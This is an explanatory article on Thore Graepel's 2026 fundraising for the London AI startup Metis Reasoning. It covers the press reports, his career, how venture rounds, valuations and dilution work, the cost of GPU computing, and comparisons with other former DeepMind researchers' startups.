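# Thore Graepel's search for funding for Metis Reasoning

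## What was reported in September 2026

Metis Reasoning is an artificial intelligence company in London. One of its four founders, Thore Graepel, is a physicist and computer scientist who helped to build AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's research laboratory. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. The founders believe that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots, cannot be trusted to reason, however large they become. In the autumn of 2026, they were looking for investors to fund the development of a different kind of system.

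On Thursday 24 September 2026, before Metis was publicly known, Bloomberg reported that Graepel wanted to raise tens of millions of dollars for the company and was starting with a small group of backers. He had left DeepMind that summer, and the talks with investors were still preliminary. The PYMNTS article *DeepMind Alumni Draw Investors Beyond Large Language Models* summarised the report and attributed the last two points to "people familiar with the matter".

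That phrase is a convention of financial journalism for almost anyone with inside knowledge, such as a founder, an adviser, or an investor who saw the pitch and turned it down. Sources' motives also vary. A leak can help a fundraising, for example, because other investors learn that a deal is on offer. Nothing published shows who talked to Bloomberg about Metis or why.

The sum is also imprecise. "Tens of millions" could mean anything from $20 million to $90 million, and the top of that range would fund a very different company from the bottom. PYMNTS gives no valuation, the price that founders and investors put on the whole company, so an outsider cannot work out how much of Metis the money would buy. Its summary also omits the investors' names, the kind of shares they would get, and the date of the closing, when they would sign and pay.

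Bloomberg gave far more detail about another startup's talks in *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), published on 30 April. The article was about Flourish, a company that Thomas Reardon was setting up to develop energy-efficient AI. It reported a valuation and named two firms, Lux Capital and Google Ventures, that had agreed to be major investors. Its sources were also anonymous, but Bloomberg explained that they lacked authority to speak publicly and warned that the terms might change. By comparison, the Metis talks seem to have been at an earlier stage, perhaps before founders and investors had agreed on a price. A short summary may also have left out some of the detail.

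### The launch in October and the state of the round

In early October, Graepel published an article on why he thinks language models do not reason. On 19 October, Metis came out of "stealth" (working without publicity) and released a white paper, though Bloomberg had already publicised the company 25 days earlier. Butcher (2026) interviewed Graepel for the startup publication Pathfounders in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*. Graepel told Butcher that the company had a working prototype.

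Butcher wrote that Graepel "is understood to be raising a big round from VCs", or venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few become very valuable. So the round was apparently still open in mid-October. Butcher gave no figure or source for this claim, although Graepel spoke on the record for the rest of the article.

It may not be independent confirmation either. Butcher refers in the same sentence to "Alphabet Inc.'s research lab". Bloomberg's house style calls for that full corporate name, which most technology writers shorten. PYMNTS, paraphrasing Bloomberg, uses nearly the same words. Butcher may well have taken the news of the round from Bloomberg, in which case everything public about it comes from one set of unnamed people.

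The "big" round and the "tens of millions" from a "small initial group" could be the same money. The word "initial" could also mean that the group's money is the first part of a larger round. Nobody has published anything that settles which is right.

Two more reports appeared on 20 October. Tech.eu's *Former Google DeepMind top researcher launches London “compute-efficient” AI company* (2026) stressed the founders' hope that their approach would need less computing power and suit robotics and engineering. That evening, Constantin (2026) described the white paper and the founding team in *Metis Reasoning*, written for the technology site The Next Web.

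By early December 2026, ten weeks after Bloomberg's report, no news outlet had reported that the round had closed. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't, since companies sometimes take the money and announce it months later. Metis was seeking investment in September, was probably still seeking it in October, and has announced no result.

### What the founders object to

The founders present Metis as an answer to the faults of LLMs, and the complaints depend on how such a model works.

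An LLM is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next token in a text. A token is typically a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a question, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

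The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights slightly, over and over, to improve the model's predictions. What the model learns about chemistry or French contract law is spread across the weights, so a user can't look it up in one place and check it.

A hallucination is a false or baseless statement that an LLM produces fluently, as though it were true. A typical example is an invented court case with a realistic name and date. Next-token prediction can easily produce such errors because a made-up citation can be as probable, token by token, as a real one.

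A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that an LLM writes before its final answer. At first users had to ask for one, with an instruction such as "let's think step by step". OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, produced these steps without being asked, and most new LLMs now do the same. The change immediately improved results in mathematics and coding. But the steps are tokens that the model generates in the same way as the answer, so people can dispute whether they show how the model really reached it.

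The white paper's complaints, as Constantin describes them, correspond closely to these terms. The complaints are that LLMs hallucinate, that nobody can audit their reasoning because the chain of thought often does not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that users can't inspect the knowledge behind an answer because it is stored in the weights. The founders add that scaling (training bigger models on more data with more computing power) will not fix these problems. Piers Ingram, one of Graepel's co-founders, made the commercial case to Tech.eu. Speaking about engineering, science, medicine and law, he said that "the arguments that the models come up with basically can't be trusted".

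These are a seller's claims about a rival product. Some have research behind them, but others are much more open to dispute. They were the reason for an investor in September to consider an unproven company when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already selling reasoning models.

### The four founders

Ingram is an entrepreneur in technology and biotechnology who, according to Constantin, has raised more than $350 million. That figure is his fundraising record, not money for Metis. Michael Warren is a robotics expert who worked at Boeing. David Berman is head of AI at Cambridge Consultants, a technology consultancy, and advises the British government and NATO on AI.

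Metis has a staff of 12, according to Constantin, who took the number from Tech.eu. Besides its London office, the company has offices in Singapore and Los Angeles, according to its white paper. The headquarters are planned for London's King's Cross, which Butcher calls an AI cluster.

The founders' mix of backgrounds fits the markets they talk about. Graepel names science, medicine and robotics as targets, and between them the founders have worked in biotechnology, aerospace and consulting. It is less clear how much time each founder gives Metis. Constantin describes Berman's post at Cambridge Consultants in the present tense, and Graepel has a part-time professorship. Investors usually ask about founders' time early, because in a company this small they are paying mostly for the founders.

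### Graepel's career

Most headlines about Metis accurately call Graepel a former DeepMind researcher or a creator of AlphaGo, but omit the nearly four years he spent elsewhere.

Graepel studied physics in Hamburg, at Imperial College London and in Berlin, and received his doctorate in machine learning from the Technical University of Berlin in 2001. He then held postdoctoral posts at ETH Zurich and at Royal Holloway in London. In 2003 he joined Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he stayed for over a decade. Both dates come from CogX's speaker biography, *Thore Graepel*. By the end of his time at Microsoft, he was a Principal Researcher and ran the group on online services and advertising, according to the biography that UCL ELLIS (2016), a machine learning network at University College London (UCL), published for a talk he gave in February 2016.

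Graepel moved to DeepMind in 2015. During this first period there, he worked on AlphaGo and led the multi-agent team, which studied how several learning systems behave in a shared environment. He also became part-time Chair of Machine Learning at UCL. Altos Labs' *Thore Graepel, PhD* describes that chair in the past tense, but Butcher still gave him the title in October 2026, so he probably still holds it.

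He then left to work in biology at Altos Labs, a company that tries to restore the health of ageing or damaged cells. The company launched in January 2022 (Future Timeline, 2022), and its launch announcement, carried by the life-science network One Nucleus, named Graepel as global head of computational science, artificial intelligence and machine learning. The London Institute's *Thore Graepel* gives his rank as Senior Vice President. He later became a Distinguished Fellow and worked with the company's biologists.

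Graepel probably returned to DeepMind around early autumn 2025. In *From Alpha Go to Altos* (2025), the members' club Pi Capital advertised a lunchtime talk for 15 October and billed him as a current fellow at Altos. On 30 October, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, announced him as a trustee in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025) and wrote that he had "recently returned" to Google DeepMind. Event biographies are often out of date, so he may have moved some weeks before the talk.

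| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Doctorate in machine learning, Technical University of Berlin |
| 2003 to about 2015 | Microsoft Research, Cambridge |
| 2015 to about the start of 2022 | Google DeepMind, first period, including AlphaGo |
| January 2022 to about autumn 2025 | Altos Labs, first as an executive, then as Distinguished Fellow |
| About autumn 2025 to summer 2026 | Google DeepMind, second period |
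| From 2026 | Metis Reasoning |

So his second period at DeepMind probably lasted less than a year. His title was Distinguished Researcher in AGI Futures, according to the London Institute, where he is a governor. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the job as leading a team on "post-AGI futures", which sounds more like studying what happens after such systems arrive than building them. Neither description mentions a new reasoning system.

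A researcher who leaves a laboratory with a team and a recent result gives investors something they can partly examine. Graepel's best-known result at DeepMind was ten years old when Bloomberg wrote about him. In the intervening years he ran the computational side of a biotechnology company, which is relevant experience for selling to scientists. The case for Metis therefore rests on whether the ideas behind AlphaGo carry over to general reasoning, and on his record of building things across three employers. According to Butcher, the people who have tried the Metis prototype are scientists with links to the founders' biotechnology ventures, and the company had published no independent benchmarks when it launched.

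## How a first round works and what tens of millions of dollars buy

A first round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares, or of rights to shares, to outside investors. The names of rounds are a poor guide to their size. A "seed" round used to pay for a prototype and a few salaries, and a "Series A" for expansion once the product worked. But Poetiq (2026), a six-person company founded by two former DeepMind researchers, announced a seed round of $45.8 million. Metis could call a round of the size Bloomberg reported either a seed or a Series A.

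### From first talks to payment

A round begins with meetings in which the founders explain the idea, show what they have built and say how much money they want. A partner at a venture capital firm who likes the company then has to persuade colleagues, often over several weeks. Meanwhile the founders look for a lead investor, the firm that negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in the most money. Other investors mostly join on the lead's terms. Until a lead commits, they can easily express interest and wait, and a round can stall for months.

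The lead makes its offer in a term sheet, a summary of the deal a few pages long. Very little of it is legally binding. Paper Rock Docs, which sells templates for such documents, lists the binding parts as confidentiality, fees, governing law and exclusivity. Under exclusivity, the founders may not negotiate with anyone else for some weeks, but the investor can still withdraw, so founders try to compare offers before they sign one.

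Investors keep that freedom for quite a long time. An old model term sheet from the BVCA, the British venture capital trade body, makes the investment conditional on final legal documents, approval by the investor's own committee, and satisfactory due diligence (the investor's checks on the company).

A company as young as Metis has few accounts or customers to check, so most of this work would concern the people and the technology. An investor's experts might test the prototype on their own problems, since its only known testers have links to the founders. Employers often have rights to what their staff invent, so lawyers would check whether DeepMind or any of the founders' other employers could claim part of the technology. The lawyers would also look for any promise not to compete with a former employer.

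If the checks go well, the lawyers turn the term sheet into contracts. Many British rounds start from the *Model Documents For Early Stage Investments*, a standard set from UK Private Capital, formerly the BVCA. In the subscription agreement, the investors agree to buy shares at a set price, and the company gives warranties, which are promises that certain statements about it are true. A disclosure letter lists the exceptions. The shareholders' agreement covers how the owners will run the company, and the articles of association set out the rights of each class of share.

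Davis Polk, an American law firm, says these documents are widely used for Series A rounds in Britain. Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments* warns that they may not suit seed rounds, though Cambridge Angels' *BVCA Model Docs* notes that companies increasingly use them for seed rounds anyway. The documents are probably the best public guide to what Metis would sign to raise tens of millions of dollars from professional investors. The round closes when the company issues the shares and the investors pay, on the day of signing or soon afterwards.

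In September, PYMNTS called the Metis talks "preliminary", which most likely means nobody had signed a term sheet. Many talks end at this stage. The partner's colleagues may vote no, every firm may prefer to follow rather than lead, or the founders may want a price that nobody will pay.

The sum can also change. Venture firms often aim for a fixed share of a company, say 20%. If a firm wants 20% of Metis and thinks the company will be worth $80 million after the investment, it will offer $16 million, even if the founders asked for $40 million. Strong demand from investors raises the sum, because a higher price lets the founders take more money without giving up more of the company.

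### Valuation and ownership

Suppose, for illustration, that Metis raises $40 million. The pre-money valuation is what Metis and its investors agree the company is worth just before the investment. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the $40 million, and the investors' share is $40 million divided by the post-money valuation.

| Pre-money valuation | New money | Post-money valuation | Investors' share |
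|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $40 million | $100 million | 40% |
| $160 million | $40 million | $200 million | 20% |
| $360 million | $40 million | $400 million | 10% |

The company has the same $40 million to spend in every row. What changes is how much of it the founders give up.

Press reports don't always make clear whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. In April, Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) specified that Sooth Labs, a startup founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million including the new money. Investors in the round would therefore get about 15% of the company. If $335 million had been the pre-money valuation, they would have got 13%.

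Each later sale of new shares dilutes the existing owners, shrinking their percentages. Suppose Metis's founders own 90% of the company and the staff own the rest. A round that gives investors 20% of the company leaves the founders with four-fifths of their 90%, which is 72%. A second 20% round leaves them with 57.6%, or 14.4% each if the four have equal stakes. Their smaller stake may still be worth more. If the post-money valuation is $200 million in the first round and $1 billion in the second, the founders' combined stake rises from $144 million to $576 million on paper.

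Founders usually lose a bit more than this. Investors often ask the company to set aside new shares for future employees and to count them in the pre-money valuation, which dilutes only the existing owners. If these shares make up 10% of the company after the first round, the founders have 63%, not 72%.

Dilution affects the first investors too, which is one reason venture firms need their few successes to be enormous. A firm that buys 20% of Metis for $40 million will own 12.8% after two more rounds that each sell 20% of the company. To make ten times its money, it would need Metis to be worth about $3.1 billion.

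### Shares now or shares later

In a priced round, the company and the investors agree on a valuation, and the investors get preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack. If they can't agree on a valuation, or want to move faster than the legal work allows, the company can take the money at once and issue the shares later.

American startups often raise money before setting a share price by using a SAFE, short for "simple agreement for future equity". The closest British equivalent is an advance subscription agreement, under which an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue at its next priced round, usually at a discount. A convertible loan note has the same purpose, but it is a debt until it converts into shares, so it normally carries interest and the investor may be able to demand repayment.

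Suppose an early backer puts in $8 million with a 20% discount, and a later round sells shares at $1 each. The backer pays 80 cents a share and gets 10 million shares, worth $10 million at the new price. Many agreements also include a valuation cap. If the cap is $80 million and the later round has a pre-money valuation of $160 million, the backer pays about half the new price and gets roughly 16 million shares.

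An agreement of this kind would suit the "small initial group" of backers that Bloomberg reported. They could pay Metis straight away, and a lead investor could set the price afterwards. Founders, however, may not know how much of the company they have sold until the next round. There is no public evidence that Metis has signed one.

### What investors get besides shares

The most important extra right is usually the liquidation preference, which decides who gets paid first when the company is sold or closes. Under the usual terms, investors receive either their money back or their percentage of the proceeds, whichever is larger. If investors paid $40 million for 20% of Metis and another company later bought it for $100 million, their 20% would be worth only $20 million, so they would take $40 million and everyone else would share $60 million. If the price were $500 million, they would take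 20%, or $100 million. The two amounts are equal at a price of $200 million, the post-money valuation.

Older British model documents technically required investors to convert their preferred shares into ordinary shares before they could take the percentage. The 2023 version removed that requirement, according to Marriott Harrison's *BVCA model documents for early stage investments updated* (2023).

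Investors also get some control. Paper Rock Docs' template covers the right to appoint a director and a list of decisions that need the investors' consent. Typical examples are selling the company, issuing more shares and borrowing heavily. A firm with 20% of the shares can therefore block decisions that it couldn't block with its votes alone.

Investors may also pay in stages. Under the BVCA's old term sheet, they must pay a second instalment if the company meets agreed milestones, and they may pay it earlier, at the original share price, whenever they like. This lets them withhold the second instalment if the work goes badly, or use it to buy shares for less than they are now worth if the work goes very well.

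Graepel has already suggested a possible milestone. He told Butcher that an "industry-hardened" system would be available for outside testing in three to six months, which means between January and April 2027. If $15 million of a $40 million round depended on that system, Metis could safely plan to spend only $25 million, though the announced figure would probably still be $40 million.

### How long $40 million would last

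A company's runway is the time it can operate before its cash runs out. Metis's main costs are probably staff and computing. If each of the 12 people Constantin counted costs $500,000 a year, including payroll taxes and office space, staff would cost $6 million a year. The $500,000 figure is a guess, since Metis has not published its pay.

AI companies rent graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the many multiplications a neural network needs. Nvidia's H100 is a common choice. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the mid-October price per chip at $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and a median of $3.53 in advertised ones. The lower figure is a better guide for a steady customer because it reflects what customers paid and gives more weight to large rentals.

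Running 256 H100s constantly at $2.74 per chip per hour costs about $6.1 million a year. Including pay, Metis would spend $12.1 million a year, so $40 million would last a little over three years. The table adds a larger cluster and a newer Nvidia chip, the B300. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported a B300 price of $7.19 an hour in late November, up from $4.55 a year earlier.

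| Chips | Price per chip-hour | Rent per year | Rent and pay per year | $40 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 H100s | $2.74 | $6.1 million | $12.1 million | 40 months |
| 2,048 H100s | $2.74 | $49.2 million | $55.2 million | 9 months |
| 256 B300s | $7.19 | $16.1 million | $22.1 million | 22 months |
| 2,048 B300s | $7.19 | $129.0 million | $135.0 million | under 4 months |

A B300 does much more work in an hour than an H100, so Metis would need fewer B300s for the same job. Even so, the number of chips matters more than any other choice in the table.

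Founders raise money largely to hire. With 40 people and 256 H100s, the money would last about 18 months. If Metis kept its 12 people but had to pay $1 million for each, it would last about 26 months.

How long the money would last also depends on the size of the round, which press reports give only as tens of millions of dollars. If the company spent $12.1 million a year, $20 million would last 20 months and $90 million more than seven years.

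In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis put the rent on one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or closely related H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Providers also typically want 25% in advance for contracts of three months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. On a one-year contract for 2,048 H100s, that would be about $12.3 million, nearly a third of the round.

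By December the market had eased for small customers. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported SemiAnalysis's estimate that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November. It also quoted Elon Musk, who wrote that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for large, well-connected ones. Five thousand H100s would cost about $120 million a year, so Metis would be a small customer even if it raised $90 million.

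### What "compute-efficient" would have to mean

Tech.eu called Metis a "compute-efficient" company in its headline. The phrase could refer to the computing power needed to develop the system or to produce each answer.

The size of the round matters most for development. In a year, 256 H100s provide 2.2 million chip-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, took about 2.8 million hours on a similar chip, excluding earlier experiments. At $2.74 an hour, that would cost $7.6 million. Metis could afford one such run, but not the many trials that normally come first, and V3 dates from December 2024. Metis would probably have to use small networks or build on models that others have trained, as Poetiq does with software that runs on top of other companies' LLMs. Building on existing models avoids the cost of training, but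 the company or its customers pay for every token.

The cost of each answer is harder to beat than it sounds, because LLMs have become very cheap to run. In September, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimated that running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on rented chips costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are never idle. At those rates, an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs between 0.24 and 0.7 cents.

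The same money buys between three and nine seconds on one H100. To be cheaper per answer, Metis would have to run its whole system in that time, including the neural networks that process the question and the evidence. It would have more time per answer if it were competing with a company that leaves its chips idle for part of the day, or with a closed model. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost.

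According to Butcher, Metis claims that it can save computation by storing knowledge it has verified and reusing it, instead of generating each answer afresh. Whether this works depends on how often questions overlap. Suppose that a new answer costs Metis five times as much as an LLM's, because its system has to gather and check evidence, and that an answer from stored knowledge costs a tenth as much. If *h* is the share of questions that the store can answer, then the average cost, compared with an LLM's, is

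5 × (1 − *h*) + 0.1 × *h*

This falls below 1 only when *h* is above about 82%. A hospital with thousands of questions about the same few hundred drugs might reach that level, but a research laboratory, which mostly asks new questions, might not. The multipliers are invented, but whenever checking is expensive, the system has to reuse its knowledge many times to recover the cost. Companies that sell LLMs can also store and reuse some of their work.

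The efficiency claim probably matters less to customers than the claim about trust. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends six minutes checking an answer, the check costs $10, more than a thousand times as much as the tokens. A system whose answers needed less checking could be worth buying even if it used far more computing power. Efficiency does matter to investors, because it affects how long their money lasts. A fair test would compare the cost per correct answer on the same questions, including what Metis spent building its store of knowledge.

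### How such a financing goes wrong

A high valuation in the first round can cause trouble in the second. Suppose that Metis has 200 million shares, including 40 million that investors bought at $1 each. Two years later it needs another $25 million, but its results are disappointing and new investors will pay only 50 cents a share. Metis has to issue 50 million shares instead of 25 million. The founders' stake falls from 72% to 57.6%, whereas at the old price it would have fallen only to 64%.

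The first investors also have some protection against a lower price. Cambridge Angels describes "broad-based" anti-dilution provisions as standard in the British model documents. A formula of this type averages the old and new prices across all the shares in the company:

(200 million × $1.00 + 50 million × $0.50) ÷ 250 million = $0.90

Metis then gives the first investors about 4.4 million free shares, enough to bring the average price they paid down to 90 cents. That reduces the founders' stake to 56.6%. The liquidation preferences now total $65 million. If someone then bought Metis for $80 million, the investors would take $65 million and the founders and staff would share the remaining $15 million. Some employees would realize this and leave.

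Long computing contracts can also hurt a startup. According to SemiAnalysis, smaller AI laboratories mostly rent chips for one to three years, and a growing number want to commit for more than four. Renting 256 H100s for three years at $2.74 an hour each would cost $18.4 million, nearly half of a $40 million round. Metis would owe that money even if it changed its design and left the chips idle. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that rising rents were pushing Indian startups into three-year contracts, which many investors refuse to fund because the models change so quickly.

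Short contracts, by contrast, expose a startup to price increases at renewal. An executive at Neysa, an Indian cloud provider, told Mint that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50–70%. A 50% increase would add about $3 million a year to Metis's bill for 256 chips. Some cloud companies offer startups investment, or credits to spend on the cloud company's machines. Credits save cash at first, but the startup pays full price once they run out, and moving to another provider can take engineers months.

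A large laboratory can also hire the team. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the startup Inflection, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, along with most of Inflection's staff. Microsoft paid to license Inflection's models but did not buy the company. If four people left Metis, it would lose a third of its team.

Investors try to discourage this by making founders earn their shares over several years and taking back some of the value if they leave early. By default, though, the British model articles let founders resign without losing the value of their shares, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *BVCA publishes new versions of its model investment documents*, although investors may still insist on the older wording. A deal like Inflection's might not trigger the liquidation preference, because nobody buys the company. An investor in Metis would therefore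 want the contract to define "sale" broadly enough to cover a large licence agreement.

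## What other researchers leaving Google DeepMind have raised

Several researchers who left Google's AI laboratories shortly before Graepel have raised or sought more than ten times what he reportedly wants. The table lists eight of their companies, with Metis for comparison.

| Company | Founders | Approach | Sum | Valuation | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | Automated experiments, starting with AI research | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | December 2026 | Closed |
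| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning by trial and error | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | April 2026 | Closed |
| Emulate | Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill, Philip Ball | Simulated worlds | Up to $700 million | $3 billion or $3.7 billion | September 2026 | In talks |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Tim Rocktäschel and others | AI that improves itself | Over $600 million | $4 billion | By September 2026 | Reported as raised |
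| Embo | Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan | Simulated worlds for training robots | $110 million | Not reported | November 2026 | Closed |
| Elorian | Andrew Dai, Yinfei Yang | Reasoning about images | $55 million | Not reported | 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Poetiq | Shumeet Baluja, Ian Fischer | Software that runs on top of LLMs | $45.8 million | Undisclosed | January 2026 | Closed |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini | AI for designing chips | $35 million | $750 million | December 2025 | Closed |
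| Metis Reasoning | Thore Graepel and three others | Explicit knowledge and structured reasoning | Tens of millions | Not reported | September 2026 | In talks |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. Discovery Loop announced on 2 December that its funding round had closed. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also invested, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. The company did not disclose its valuation, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

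There are two candidates for that valuation. In September, Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* cited a Business Insider report that the company was seeking funding at a $50 billion valuation, weeks after seeking $1 billion at around $10 billion. The December sum is close to the planned $1 billion, so the $10 billion valuation seems more likely. Assuming a pre-money valuation, the investors would have received about 11% of the company at $10 billion, or just over 2% at $50 billion.

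Emulate's round may not have closed, as no outlet had reported a closing by early December. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026), published on 17 September, compared two press reports of the talks. The Financial Times gave a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion and Bloomberg gave $3 billion. The difference equals the $700 million that Emulate hoped to raise, so one newsroom may have mistaken a post-money figure for a pre-money one.

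For Recursive Superintelligence, StartupCafe's *Cea mai mare finanțare seed primită de un startup european* reported $500 million in the spring, possibly rising to $1 billion. Exame's *Essa startup nasceu há um mês* (2026) put the total above $600 million by September. Elorian's $55 million is the least certain number in the table and could be either a target or a completed round.

The companies closest to Metis in size are Poetiq and Ricursive. Ricursive's founders created AlphaChip, a Google system for laying out computer chips. The company raised $35 million by selling a stake of less than 5% (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). A startup can therefore raise a modest sum at a high valuation, though Metis may not be able to get the same price.

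### Silver and Graepel

Ineffable is the most useful comparison because David Silver and Graepel both worked on AlphaGo, are both professors at University College London, and set up in London within a year of each other. Silver had the larger part in AlphaGo. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that he led the research and then led the work on AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone.

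They also both think language models are not enough, but they disagree about what is missing. LLMs learn from what people have written, and Silver thinks this limits them to building on human knowledge. According to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" and wants a renewable alternative, meaning systems that teach themselves.

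His method is reinforcement learning, in which a program, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Ineffable plans to train its agents in simulated environments.

Graepel's complaint is about where knowledge is stored. He wants a system that records its beliefs and the evidence for them, and changes that record only when the evidence is good enough. Butcher reports that he would still use neural networks to interpret language and images. Metis can therefore build on the human data that Silver wants to leave behind.

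Both founders need a substitute for the rules of Go, which determine who has won and so give a learning program a perfect reward. Ineffable needs rewards and simulations for problems that have no such rules, and an agent that trains in a faulty simulation can learn to exploit the faults. Metis needs a reliable way to decide whether evidence supports a claim, for example in medicine. Neither company has published a solution.

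Ineffable also has more people than Metis who have built such systems together. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it hired six senior staff in September, whom it calls cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Graepel is the only one of Metis's four founders known to have worked at DeepMind.

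### How much of the gap is computing?

Trial and error takes a lot of computing power because the system has to produce its own training data. In their 2018 paper on AlphaZero in *Science*, Silver and his colleagues reported using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the practice games, and fewer than a hundred to learn from them. Simulating a move in Go takes very little computing power, since a computer can update the board almost instantly. Simulating a realistic laboratory or city would take far more per step.

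In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The company had no product at the time, as Stanciuc noted, so the computing was for research.

If Ineffable employed 100 people at $1 million a year each, twice the cost per person assumed earlier for Metis, its staff would cost roughly $300 million over three years, leaving $800 million. At the October price of $2.74 per chip-hour, that would rent about 11,000 H100s around the clock over the same period.

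If the same company rented only 256 H100s, as in the earlier example for Metis, it would need about $318 million for the three years. On these guesses, computing accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between $1.1 billion and $40 million. Even without the extra computing, Ineffable would need about eight times as much money as Metis.

Other companies in the table also suggest that computing is only part of the explanation. Emulate and Embo both work on world models, which are AI systems that learn to simulate how an environment behaves. *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Embo trains its model to predict internet video. This takes a great deal of computing, yet Embo raised less than a sixth of what Emulate sought. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion even though, according to The Indian Express (2026), Google had agreed to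 provide it with computing for a year.

Competition between investors probably explains much of the rest. When Silver left DeepMind, two partners from Sequoia Capital flew to London to meet him, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The company's expected valuation then was about $4 billion before the new money. Adding the $1.1 billion gives $5.1 billion, so the figure in the table probably includes the new money, and the new investors would own about 22%.

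Google invested in Ineffable and Discovery Loop and rents computers to both, so part of what it puts in will return as cloud revenue. This makes a large investment in a company with heavy computing needs less costly for Google than for a venture firm. A company that promises to use little computing has less to offer a cloud provider, and no report has linked Google to the Metis round.

### Why researchers left in 2026

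The departures that attracted the most attention came on 5 August. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, moved from chief executive to chairman and became Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean and his three co-founders left the same day to start Discovery Loop, and Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

The flagship model in the latest generation of Gemini, Google's family of LLMs, had missed a planned June launch, The Indian Express reported, and investors worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, left for Anthropic.

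Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind day to day. He is responsible for Gemini, longer-term research, the Gemini app and Google's developer tools, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. An unnamed source told Reuters that senior people in Google's cloud business welcomed the appointment and expected Gemini to become more product-oriented. A researcher whose project was unrelated to Gemini might reasonably have seen this as bad news.

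The August reorganisation can't explain every departure. Silver had gone by January, and Poetiq's founders started their company in June 2025. Graepel left "this summer", but nobody has published the date, so he may have decided to leave before the reorganisation. Kavukcuoglu was reportedly running much of the laboratory before then.

After Graepel published his article on reasoning, someone on X asked why DeepMind had not supported the research. Graepel replied that the leading laboratories were betting on scaling, that auditable reasoning needs a different architecture, and that radical new ideas are sometimes harder to carry out inside a large organisation. The questioner was disappointed, having expected DeepMind to look hardest for alternatives. Sina Tech reported the exchange in *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026).

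Graepel did not say that DeepMind had rejected a proposal, and his account also helps him pitch the company to investors, who want to know why Google isn't doing this itself. But others have described the same problem elsewhere. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before founding a startup, said that this kind of basic research was no longer possible at such a commercial company, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

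Google does not appear to have answered Graepel publicly. A spokesperson confirmed Silver's departure when he left and called his contributions "invaluable". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised Dean and Ghemawat and said Google would work with Discovery Loop as an investor and cloud partner. Alphabet gave no reason for the August moves or their timing. Some DeepMind researchers still think LLMs can achieve much more, so the laboratory may have concentrated on them as much out of conviction as because of commercial pressure.

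### Why investors back them

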